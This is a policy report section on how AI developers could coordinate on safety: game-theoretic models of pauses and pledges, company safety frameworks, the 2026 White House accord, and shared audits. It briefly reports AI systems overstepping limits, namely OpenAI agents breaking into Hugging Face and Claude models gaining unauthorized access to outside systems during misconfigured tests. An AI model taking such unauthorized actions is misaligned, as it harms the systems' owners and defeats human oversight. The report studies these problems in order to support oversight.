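
Participants must stay ahead of outsiders and also be better off than if nobody had joined. The economist Thomas Schelling studied the second condition in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973). He considered groups in which each person prefers to skip a restraint whatever the others do, but benefits when others accept it. He defined *k* as the smallest number of people who can restrain themselves and be better off than if nobody did, even when no one else joins them.

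Gan does not calculate *k*, but the formulas for the contest between developers give it. Suppose *m* of *N* evenly matched developers accept a month's delay and the rest carry on. Each participant loses ground only to the *N* − *m* outsiders, so the delay costs it

*r* + *κπ*(*N* − *m*)/*N*

as a share of its stake, where *r* is the monthly discount rate, *κ* the contest sensitivity and *π* the prize's share of the industry's value. In return the total hazard falls by *mV*/*N*, where *V* is the value of a month. The participants therefore gain if

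*V* > (*Nr* + *κπ*(*N* − *m*))/*m*

The table applies this to three developers and to the measure that delays them by 0.28 months.

| Participants | *V* needed for them to gain | Effect on each if they believe the risk of catastrophe is 75% | Effect on each if they believe it is 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.25% a month | 0 | −0.6% |
| 2 | 2.25% a month | +1.1% | −0.1% |
| 3 | 0.25% a month | +2.2% | +0.4% |

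At a believed risk of 75%, *k* is 2, so two developers can go ahead without the third. At 25%, *k* is 3, so all three must join. Adding the second participant changes the required *V* the most, because it increases the safety benefit and leaves one rival, instead of two, that could profit from the delay.

The calculation assumes that outsiders keep their old pace. Gan's model supports this assumption for a small delay. The size of the prize determines whether rivals respond by slowing down or speeding up, and Gan's baseline prize is exactly the size at which they do neither.

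### Why groups that enforce themselves stay small

Schelling's *k* is the smallest group that would gain by cooperating, and outsiders gain even more because they enjoy the added safety without contributing to it. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), the economist Scott Barrett examined how many countries would stay in a treaty under those conditions. He found that a treaty can keep many members only when cooperation adds little to what countries would achieve separately.

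A simple version with ten developers shows why. Each developer that exercises restraint loses 5 and gives all ten, including itself, a benefit *b*. If *b* is 2, two participants would each gain 4 and lose 5, while three would each gain 6 and lose 5, so *k* is 3. Nobody wants to leave a group of three, because the other two would then lose more than they gained and would also give up. But a fourth developer would lose 5 and gain only an extra 2 by joining, so it stays out, knowing that the three will continue without it.

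| Benefit *b* from each participant | Size of the stable group | Gain to each participant | Gain to each outsider | Share of the possible total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 of 10 | 1 | 6 | 30% |
| 1.2 | 5 of 10 | 1 | 6 | 50% |
| 0.6 | 9 of 10 | 0.4 | 5.4 | 90% |

Nearly all developers take part in the bottom row, but full cooperation would be worth only 1 to each of them. In the top row it would be worth 15 to each, but the developers miss out on most of that.

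AI has an advantage over climate policy here because three or four developers may make up most of the industry. In the example with three developers and a believed risk of 25%, a developer would gain about 1% of its stake by staying out while the other two kept the measure, compared with 0.4% by joining. But the other two would each lose 0.1% and would soon stop, so the third does better to join. The agreement holds because it needs all three. With five developers, the same prize and the same total danger, *k* is 4, so the fifth can stay out at the others' expense.

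Barrett's logic is also a reason not to invite every developer. A developer a year behind adds little danger at the frontier and cannot overtake anyone soon, so the participants lose little by leaving it out. Including it would make the group depend less on each of the other members.

### What one developer achieves alone

A company that takes the danger seriously might slow down by itself and hope that others follow. Gan compared this with a shared rule. The race starts at 50% research and a 75% probability of catastrophe. One of the three developers then cuts its research, and the other two choose their best response.

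| Research share of the restrained developer | Rivals' research share | Catastrophe probability | Catastrophe probability if all three adopt the same share | Share of the common rule's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

The top row uses the pace that is best for the developers as a group. The restrained developer has almost dropped out of the contest, so each rival now expects to win the prize half the time instead of a third. Each rival therefore has more to lose in a catastrophe and slows down a little. But the rivals' research still produces most of the original danger.

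Under Gan's payoff formula, if only one of the three developers is restrained, its chance of winning the prize falls from one in three to about 1%. Its expected payoff falls by about a fifth, even though the world is safer, while each rival's payoff roughly doubles. If a common rule held all three to the same pace, each developer's payoff would more than triple.

Restraint by one company is therefore a poor substitute for an agreement, at least when the restraint is severe. But an 18-point fall in the probability of catastrophe is still a very large benefit to everyone outside the industry. The model also holds rivals' beliefs about the danger fixed, whereas a single company's example might change them.

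### How many people have to agree

In *An easy coordination problem?* (2026), the AI researcher Katja Grace questions whether coordination is as hard as people suppose. Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei all say that AI poses a grave risk, and all run companies or laboratories that are building it. Grace asks what would stop them if they met and decided to pause together. They are rich, powerful and capable, and could presumably persuade the other people they need and work out how to police the pause. She counts China's leader among those people but sees no reason to assume he can't be persuaded.

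The post is a page long and more of a challenge than a plan. But it shows a weakness in the common view, which treats the race as beyond anyone's control even though a handful of identifiable people make the main decisions.

The reply is that investors, governments and, most obviously, outsiders would undo such a deal. Grace's four executives do not include the head of Meta, whose best model in April 2026 scored only about a point below Anthropic's on Epoch AI's index. A long pause would also let open-weight developers catch up, and nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release.

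Chief executives also answer to boards and shareholders, who may not share their fears. Shareholders have much less reason to object to a safety measure if other developers adopt it too. To an investor who sees no danger at all, the measure that takes 2.5% of compute does a company eleven times as much harm if only that company adopts it as if all three developers do.

Governments could block a deal or make it possible. Gan notes that competition law may be a problem even for the White House accord, because its signatories promised to meet regularly to set safety standards. A private pact to slow research would go further. But the accord also brought together the heads of rival companies, including Meta.

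Specifying how long a safety measure would delay developers resolves much of this dispute. For a delay of days or weeks, Grace is close to right. An agreement among the heads of perhaps five American companies would be enough, even without China. For a pause of a year, the reply to Grace is stronger, because the Chinese government would have to take part and the agreement would have to survive changes of management, investors and possibly presidents.

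### When two rival states would both hold back

Critics of an international pause usually assume that each state is better off racing whatever the other does. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) test that assumption in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* with a model of two states competing to build superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human ability in almost every economically relevant field). Each state either races, which carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses, which carries none. A safe win is worth 1, and a safe loss is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. In a catastrophe, each state loses *C*.

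The better-equipped state wins with probability

*P* = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/*σ*))

if both make the same choice. Here Δ is its lead in capability and *σ* measures how uncertain the outcome is. Racing against a rival that pauses adds 0.15 to a state's capability. Write *q* for a state's chance of losing when both make the same choice. The state prefers to pause alongside a pausing rival if

*C* ≥ (*W*/0.15)(1 − e^(−0.15/*σ*))*q* − 1

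and prefers to pause even against a racing rival if

*C* ≥ (0.85*W*/0.15)(e^(0.15/*σ*) − 1)*q* − 1

The table shows these for a winner-take-all contest (*W* = 1) with little uncertainty (*σ* = 0.1). In the right-hand column, one state has a clear lead (Δ = 0.2), which gives it an 88% chance of winning.

| Outcome | Evenly matched states | One state clearly ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | *C* below 1.6 | *C* below 1.4 |
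| Both race or both pause, depending on trust | *C* from 1.6 to 8.9 | – |
| Leader pauses, follower races | – | *C* from 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Both pause | *C* above 8.9 | *C* above 3.6 |

A government that considers losing control of AI ten times as bad as winning is good would pause in all these cases. One that considers it twice as bad would pause only if it trusted an evenly matched rival or was well ahead. Doubling the uncertainty lowers the two cutoffs for evenly matched states to about 0.8 and 2.2, because cutting corners then adds less to the chance of winning.

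The right-hand column shows a drawback of extending the American lead. A longer lead makes it easier for the United States to hold back, but it also gives China less to lose by taking risks. China would need a *C* of 3.6 to join a leader that paused, compared with 1.6 if the two were level. A leader that wants the follower to pause too may have to offer something in exchange.

In the model, "pausing" means developing with full precautions at a capability cost of 0.15, so a state that pauses can still win. The results therefore fit a strict safety requirement better than a ban. Roussel and colleagues also assume that both states agree on *C* and act as single decision-makers, though they acknowledge that elections and party politics can lead a government to act against its long-term interest. They infer from opinion polls, expert statements and safety summits that governments' estimates of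 *C* are rising. This evidence shows growing concern, but not whether any government's estimate is above 1.6. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

Some American policy groups want the United States to raise the question with China. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urges the two governments to discuss pacing in their September talks on AI, and IFP, a think tank, recommends using those talks to prepare ways of verifying an agreement.

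### What AI could copy from the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and every member of the United Nations has ratified it. It took effect only after at least eleven countries, which together accounted for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals, had ratified it. Members had to stop importing the chemicals from non-members, and later also had to stop exporting the chemicals to them and buying products from them that contained the chemicals.

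In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), Barrett credits much of the Montreal Protocol's success to its limits on trade with nonmembers. When few countries belong, a ban on trade with outsiders hurts the members most. Once members make up most of the market, staying out becomes expensive, and the remaining countries join. The entry threshold protected early members until the treaty was large enough to draw in the rest. Ozone was an easier problem than AI, though. Chemical companies were developing substitutes, and the United States expected such large health benefits that acting alone would have been worthwhile.

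An AI agreement could copy the entry threshold, but it would be better to name the developers that must join, including every one that is at the frontier or behind it by less than the delay the agreement imposes. Two-thirds of the world's compute would be the wrong measure. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of it at the end of 2025, so those five could bring the agreement into force without OpenAI, Anthropic or any Chinese developer.

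Limiting chip sales could pressure China to join an agreement, since Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia. But the United States already restricts chip sales to China regardless of what China does about safety. A restriction gives China a reason to join only if joining would relax it, and relaxing it would shorten the American lead unless the agreement also limited what China did with the chips. Smuggling also weakens the pressure. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's AI compute through 2025.

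The treaty's treatment of poorer countries may be more useful. It gave them ten extra years to comply, and a fund set up in 1990 helped pay their costs. AI developers behind the leaders could similarly get free access to the leaders' safety techniques, or face less strict requirements until they come within a few months of the frontier.

The Montreal members also considered banning goods made *with* the chemicals but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with a solvent. They dropped the idea as impractical because nobody could identify those goods. A ban on software or designs made with AI from a developer outside the agreement would face the same difficulty, and open-weight models can be downloaded from abroad.

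## Designing voluntary commitments

A promise to keep a safety measure helps only if it changes what rivals expect or what they can gain by skipping it. Developers can make such a promise in three ways: they can pledge to keep the measure whatever others do, pledge to keep it as long as rivals match it, or sign a pledge that takes effect only once enough others have signed.

### Which game each pledge solves

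In the two-developer game, if skipping the safety measure gives an advantage of 3, one believable unconditional pledge to keep it is enough, because the rival then does better by keeping it too. If the advantage is 6, the rival does better by skipping, and the developer that pledged gets the worst result in the game. Unconditional pledges therefore suit assurance games, like the first case, and measures that a developer would keep anyway because its customers want them.

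How much an exit clause helps depends on how soon a developer finds out that its rival has skipped the measure. Suppose both developers promise to keep it until they discover that the other has skipped it, and that discovery takes a share *f* of the race. The cheat then enjoys its advantage, and the honest developer suffers, for only that share. If costs and danger build up evenly, keeping the measure is worthwhile when a developer's confidence in its rival is above

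*f*(*a* + *c*)/(*d* − *c* + *fc*)

The table keeps the measure's cost *c* at 1 and the expected loss *d* from an accident at 5.

| Share of the race before discovery | Confidence needed if *a* = 3 | Confidence needed if *a* = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| All of it (no exit) | 80% | Impossible |
| Half | 44% | 78% |
| A quarter | 24% | 41% |

With an advantage of 6, the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game if discovery takes less than two-thirds of the race. An exit clause can therefore solve a prisoner's dilemma, but only if each developer can see what the other is doing.

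An entry threshold solves a different problem, the reluctance to go first. In the earlier example of three developers that put the probability of catastrophe at 25%, the measure that takes 2.5% of compute benefits them only if all three adopt it. If a pledge takes effect only once all three have signed, each developer can sign without the risk of being left in a smaller group that loses by adopting the measure. The threshold does not stop a signatory from cheating afterwards, so it works best with an exit clause or a penalty.

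### A model of pledges with sanctions

Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, added pledges to a model of an AI race in which teams that skip precautions move faster but may lose everything in a setback. Before a race, two teams can agree to take precautions, and the agreement takes effect only if both accept it. A team that accepts and then skips precautions risks a sanction that slows it down, while a team that openly refuses can skip them without punishment.

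| Strategy | Pledges? | Against a team that pledges | Against a team that refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punishing pledger | Yes | Safe, and punishes cheating | Unsafe |
| Lenient pledger | Yes | Safe, and never punishes | Unsafe |
| False pledger | Yes | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Open racer | No | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Independent safe team | No | Safe | Safe |

The punishing pledger has a built-in exit clause, because it takes precautions only with teams that promise to do the same. Pledging can spread because a pledger loses nothing against open racers. When the two meet, there is no agreement, so both race and each earns what open racers earn against each other. Pledgers do better overall whenever two safe teams earn more than two unsafe ones. If an unsafe team's speed *s* is 1.5, this holds at any risk above 33%, whereas without pledges safety spreads only above 78%.

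False pledgers are the main threat to this result. Once a punishing pledger notices the cheating, it takes *x* off the cheat's speed and *y* off its own. It still wins the race if *s* − *x* is less than 1 − *y*. Han and colleagues tried *x* = 1 with two values of *y*. When *y* is 0.3, the cheat slows to 0.5 and the punisher to 0.7, so the punisher wins and cheating never spreads. When *y* is 1, the punisher stops and the cheat wins at a speed of 0.5. By the same comparison of payoffs, pledgers then have the advantage over cheats only if the risk is above 60%.

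Lenient pledgers, who keep their pledge but don't punish those who break it, are a subtler weakness. Among honest teams they do as well as punishers, so they can spread unnoticed, and false pledgers can then exploit them. Having an outside institution punish violators avoids this problem, and Han and colleagues found similar results when they added one.

The over-regulation result comes from comparing the voluntary system with one that punishes every unsafe team, whether or not it has pledged. If that punishment is effective and takes few resources, safety spreads even at a risk of 10%, where two unsafe teams would earn 0.675 each and two safe teams only 0.5. Under the voluntary system, teams in a low-risk race decline to pledge and go fast. This system is attractive to a regulator facing a new technology because nobody has to know the risk in advance to get the right outcome.

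As in the model without pledges, "right" means best for the teams, and a setback hurts only the team that took the risk. If one developer's accident can ruin the others or the public, letting that developer opt out is much harder to defend. The model also covers only agreements between pairs of teams, and it assumes a victim notices cheating after one round.

If a safety measure slows developers only a little, the sanction for skipping it can also be small. Skipping the measure that takes 2.5% of compute makes a developer about 1.6% faster, so the punishment has to slow the cheat by only about 1.6 percentage points more than it slows the punisher. Han and colleagues suggest that damage to the cheat's public reputation could serve as the punishment. Losing a few researchers or customers might well slow a company by 1.6%, provided outsiders learn of the breach.

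### What the companies have written about their rivals

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a framework for handling severe risks, and each has decided what to do if competitors are less careful.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. The commitment was nearly unconditional, but a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its requirements if a rival reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protection. Readers disagreed about how firm such promises were. In a LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter thought it would be strange to read "we will delay" as "we will delay unless others don't", while another pointed out that early writing on these policies had discussed escape clauses.

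Anthropic removed the ambiguity in February 2026 by rewriting the policy. An executive explained that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Since then, the company has separated what it will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which reached version 3.4 in July, contains commitments for three situations:

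- If Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The duty ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that *all* competitors with such models can make that argument, it will match or exceed their overall level of protection, and delay if necessary.
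- If one competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

The threshold for "highly capable" is high. It requires either a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times their cost, or AI research that has plausibly doubled the pace of progress. In an April revision, the company added that it might also pause in other circumstances.

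OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, April 2025) contains a true exit clause, which lets the company relax its safeguards if another developer releases or develops a dangerous system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, stay more protective than the other developer, and share information to show that it is. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when it appeared. In August 2026 OpenAI said it would revise the framework, for reasons related to its own models and not to competitors.

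Google DeepMind has taken a looser approach. Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) states that some safeguards protect society only if every relevant developer provides similar protection. When the company decides whether the risk of misuse is acceptable, it may consider the capabilities and safeguards of other public models. It reasons that if similar models have few safeguards, releasing its own probably adds little risk. It can also judge its security adequate if it matches that of comparable models. The April 2026 update added a lower tier of capability thresholds, but *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review in the Frontier Risk newsletter, found that the framework still relied on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

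| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of rivals' conduct | Careful rivals create a duty to match them | A careless rival permits weaker safeguards | Careless rivals make a release easier to justify |
| Evidence required | Strong evidence about all competitors | Rigorous confirmation about one | A judgement about similar public models |
| Announcement | Not part of the clause | Required | Not part of the clause |
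| Lower limit | Its own company-wide plans | Above the careless rival | "Acceptable" risk |
| If the evidence is unclear | No duty to match | Safeguards stay | Depends on the judgement |

The last row matters most, because companies usually know little about their rivals' safeguards. OpenAI stays bound until it can prove that a rival is careless, whereas Anthropic's duty to match begins only when it can prove that all its rivals are careful. If each of four competitors had an independent 80% chance of providing that proof, all four would do so only 41% of the time. Anthropic's clause resembles an entry threshold set at unanimity, because any one competitor can keep it from taking effect.

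Anthropic's wording is more candid about what a company will do under pressure, and its plans for existing models do not depend on rivals. It also gives competitors a reason to prove their own safety, since a developer that does so brings Anthropic's duty closer to taking effect. But a duty that may never take effect gives little assurance to a competitor deciding today whether to accept a delay.

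### When an exit clause becomes an excuse

An exit clause assures a cautious developer that it won't have to lose ground indefinitely if others break the commitment. It also discourages cheating, because any advantage gained will be short-lived. Both effects depend on the clause being hard to use without a real breach.

Voluntary commitments can go wrong when companies use marginal-risk reasoning, which counts only the risk a company adds to what others already pose. Suppose three companies have equally capable models, and people who want to build a weapon use whichever model is easiest to abuse. While all three have strong safeguards, the risk is low. When one company drops its safeguards, the risk rises sharply. The second and third companies then add almost nothing by dropping theirs, so each can truthfully call its contribution negligible. The first company can no longer reduce the risk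 by restoring its safeguards, because the other two models are now just as easy to abuse. All three end up with weak safeguards, and none has a reason to restore them first.

In practice, the second and third companies add some risk, because different attackers can use different models and the authorities can deal with one unprotected model more easily than three. But similar models are common at the frontier, so companies will often be able to make the argument.

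OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective than the careless rival keeps this slide from reaching the bottom. Two companies with the same clause could not keep using each other's cuts to justify their own, because each would have to remain the more protective. The requirement still lets developers weaken their protections to just above those of the least careful developer with a dangerous model. Anthropic gave a similar reason for abandoning its unilateral pledge, warning that if careful developers paused, those with the weakest protections "would set the pace". Exit clauses can let the least careful developers set the pace even if nobody pauses.

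Mistakes are also a danger. Suppose each of two rivals has a 2% chance per month of appearing to cheat when it hasn't. Over an 18-month race, the chance of at least one false alarm is 52%. If the first alarm ended the agreement for good, honest developers would be more likely to lose it than keep it. It is therefore worth taking the time to confirm apparent cheating rigorously, and a clause should also include a way to restore the agreement. None of the three companies' clauses sets out how the company would restore relaxed safeguards once its rival had improved.

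If a safety measure is only a modest burden, a developer can keep it for a while after a rival drops it. Under Gan's baseline values, a developer that keeps the 2.5% measure for a whole 18-month race while both rivals skip it loses 0.77% of its stake. Keeping it for one extra month, while the developer investigates and gives public notice, reduces its stake by about 0.04%. A sensible exit clause for such a measure could require a month's notice, suspend only the measure that the rival had dropped, and end the suspension when the rival resumed it. Developers would lose far more during a month's notice if a restraint held them to half speed, and they would be right to want a faster exit.

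### A pause that one company took alone

In late July 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) covered the AI employees' letter about slowing development. It cited experts who thought no single company could credibly slow down by itself. Three weeks later, OpenAI disclosed that it had briefly slowed down by itself. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and it had early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's framework.

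OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, on the latest models the company meant to release. OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run. It took both steps without waiting for any other developer to do the same. According to OpenAI's later *Path to Astra* (2026), the company restarted the large run on 28 August.

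Two weeks is a small delay by this report's measure, but the time is valuable. If all of OpenAI's work had been delayed, Gan's baseline would put the private loss at about 1.3% of the company's stake. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) mentions reports that OpenAI was seeking funding at a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion, and 1.3% of that is about $18 billion. The true loss was smaller, because other work continued and the company gained from avoiding another incident.

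The new monitoring may cause a longer delay than the pause did. OpenAI estimated the monitoring overhead at roughly 20% of the compute being monitored. If research used half of the company's compute and the company monitored half of that research compute, the overhead would be 5% of its total compute. In Gan's model, that would cause a delay of about 18 days over the takeoff period.

This is evidence that a company will sometimes accept a delay of weeks without a common rule. But the delay came after a serious public failure, when the company had its own strong reasons to stop. Basu also notes a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the hacking began. A framework that leads to a pause only after an accident is much less useful than one that leads to a pause before it.

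### From the September statements to the White House accord

The company leaders who backed a slower pace on 12 September 2026 were endorsing an essay Amodei had published that morning, but they promised much less than they endorsed.

The one concrete promise was to let independent evaluators work inside the companies, with offices, access badges and laptops. Anthropic committed to this unilaterally, and within days Altman said OpenAI would follow, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Amodei also hoped that the leading developers would agree to limit the rate of progress, with the help of democratic governments. Unlike the evaluator pledge, the pledge to slow down was conditional, and its condition was not stated. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, Berkowitz reported.

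Seventeen days later, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's preferred term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

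1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep models from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company acts.

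The accord relies on a promise that Trump called "morally binding" rather than on penalties, and he said that AI companies should police themselves. It doesn't mention speed, even though the leaders of four of the six companies had called for a slower pace that same month. Basu reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Sacks said that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

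The accord is an unconditional pledge. No company may drop its controls because another has dropped them, and the duties apply whether or not more companies sign. This is reasonable for measures of this kind, because auditors and board committees cost little compared with the trillions at stake in the race, and a company that has just had an accident wants most of these measures anyway.

Its weakness is that the reports go to each company's own board, so companies learn nothing from them about their rivals' safeguards. In an assurance game, developers abandon a costly safety measure because they doubt that their rivals will keep it. The signatories' regular meetings on standards could fill this gap if the companies used them to exchange audit results. OpenAI has said that AI-accelerated development "demands more than voluntary commitments" and wants mandatory national rules.

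### How well companies have kept earlier promises

In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, on subjects such as testing models before release, protecting them from theft and labelling AI-generated content. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored each company's public conduct against a detailed list of criteria. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over half. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief would need to run it. The average score for that was 17%, and eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero.

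The scores measure what companies disclosed, so a company with excellent security that published nothing about it would also score zero. Some secrecy about security is sensible. But a rival deciding whether to trust that company has the same public information as the researchers, so keeping a promise without disclosing that it was kept does little for coordination.

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025. Four more joined later. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation organization METR, lists twelve of the twenty signatories, including ten of the original sixteen, as having published frameworks. Some were late, including xAI, which had only a draft at the deadline and did not publish a final version until August 2025.

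Publishing a framework is easier than making it rigorous and keeping to it. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries, and gave them scores between 8% and 35%. The signatories had also promised, as a last resort, not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the limits they had set, with no exception for competition. Anthropic's later statement that it cannot commit unilaterally to its own industry-wide recommendations is hard to reconcile with that promise.

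Nobody has the authority to rule on whether a company has kept its voluntary commitments. In an August 2025 open letter, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro before publishing details of its safety testing. Google replied that it was meeting its commitments, and the dispute ended without a ruling.

The record suggests that companies keep promises to do easy, visible things, such as publishing a document, more reliably than promises to do demanding things that outsiders cannot see. The record cannot show how much they would have done without promising. Large companies with the most to lose from bad publicity might have published safety policies anyway.

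### Vaccine makers and chemical companies

On 8 September 2020, the heads of nine companies developing Covid-19 vaccines promised not to seek approval until large clinical trials had shown their vaccines to be safe and effective. The companies, which included Pfizer, Moderna, AstraZeneca and Johnson & Johnson, were racing for enormous rewards, and many Americans feared that the White House would rush a vaccine's approval before the November election.

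The companies kept the promise. In October the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked for safety data covering about two months after the final dose for at least half of a trial's participants. Pfizer, which had hoped for results by the end of October, applied on 20 November, and Moderna applied ten days later.

A company had little to gain by breaking this pledge, because it could not sell a vaccine without FDA authorization, and an early application without the data would probably have failed. Han and colleagues contrast this with AI, where the winner of a race can usually simply deploy its product. The Russian government, which was not bound by the pledge or the FDA, had registered its Sputnik V vaccine in August 2020, before large-scale trials.

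The pledge's effect is hard to separate from the FDA's. The pledge probably added a protection the FDA could not provide alone, because politicians who pressed the agency to lower its standards would still have needed a company willing to apply. The pledge and the FDA each made it harder to put pressure on the other.

After a gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the main American chemical trade association started Responsible Care, a set of codes on pollution and safety that its members had to adopt. The association had no explicit sanctions for members that adopted the codes and then ignored them.

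King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether membership improved companies' performance. They used the toxic emissions that American factories must report to the government, covering about 3,600 plants owned by some 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with those expected for its size and industry. Members improved more slowly than non-members.

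The comparison alone does not prove that Responsible Care did harm, since the companies that joined differed from those that stayed out. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to correct for this with data from 1988 to 2001, and estimated that membership *raised* a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase offset roughly four years of that decline. One possible reason for the increase is that the label protected polluters from criticism and stricter regulation. In the pledge model's terms, the programme gave false pledgers the same label as everyone else.

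California's SB 53 now requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. That is far less than the $13.5 billion that a sceptical company of Anthropic's size could gain by skipping even a modest measure. The law also lets companies write most of the promises it enforces, which gives cautious companies a reason to promise less. A regulator could counter this by writing the few measures it considers most important into the law and leaving companies free to promise more.

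## Designing shared evaluations and audits

A shared evaluation is a test or inspection that several developers accept on the same terms, unlike the private audits in the White House accord. It can spread the cost of designing the test, let rivals see whether a developer is keeping its pledge, and shorten the time it takes to detect a broken pledge.

### What developers gain by sharing a test

Suppose a test costs $10 million to design and $1 million to run on each developer's models. Five developers that each design their own spend $55 million in total, while five that share a design spend $15 million. The leading companies could easily afford either, so the saving matters mainly to smaller ones. Sharing a test also makes results comparable, which is worth more than the saving because a company that designs its own test can choose one it expects to pass.

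A shared test also exposes every developer who uses it to its designer's mistakes. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real outside systems during tests built by the same evaluation partner. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. If five developers had used those tests, all five could have had the same accident.

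A shared audit also makes conditional pledges more likely to take effect. If each of four competitors had an 80% chance of proving its safety, Anthropic's pledge to match careful rivals would take effect 41% of the time. If a shared audit raised each chance to 95%, the pledge would take effect 81% of the time.

The effect on the detection lag depends on how often inspectors visit and how likely each visit is to expose a breach. Suppose they visit every *t* months during an 18-month race, each visit has a chance *q* of exposing a cheat, and the cheating starts just after a visit. It then continues for an average of

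(*t*/*q*) × (1 − (1 − *q*)^(18/*t*))

months before the inspectors discover it or the race ends.

| Time between visits | Each visit certain to expose cheating | 50% chance | 25% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1 month | 2 months | 4 months |
| 3 months | 3 months | 5.9 months | 9.9 months |
| 6 months | 6 months | 10.5 months | 13.9 months |

In the earlier example, a developer that puts the probability of catastrophe at 25% gains from cheating on the measure that takes 2.5% of compute only if the cheating lasts more than about seven months. Monthly visits would therefore deter this developer even if each visit usually missed the cheating, but visits every six months with a 50% chance of finding it would not.

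### What to test, and when

Capability tests show which safeguards a model needs, and attacks on those safeguards show how well they work. Neither shows whether the developer has switched the safeguards on everywhere. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers did not cover the contractor chats for eleven months, until April 2026. Testers who attacked the public product during that time would have found working classifiers. If companies agree to run classifiers, someone therefore needs to inspect their systems as well as their models.

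A pledge must also be precise enough for an inspector to tell when a company has broken it. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove. She would rather have outside investigators produce new evidence than check those claims. This is a good argument about the control problem, where nobody has settled how to measure the danger. It applies less to modest safety measures, such as screening every conversation with a classifier, because there is a definite answer to whether a company does this.

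The right time for a test depends on the danger. Before training begins, an auditor can only test the model's predecessor and check the developer's plans, but stopping then wastes the least money. A test before release is early enough to prevent most misuse by customers but may be too late to prevent a loss of control. In Gan's calibration, half of the danger comes from having a capable model in use and half from training a stronger one, and a company can do both without releasing anything. The useful test for loss of control therefore comes before the company lets its own staff and AI agents use the model.

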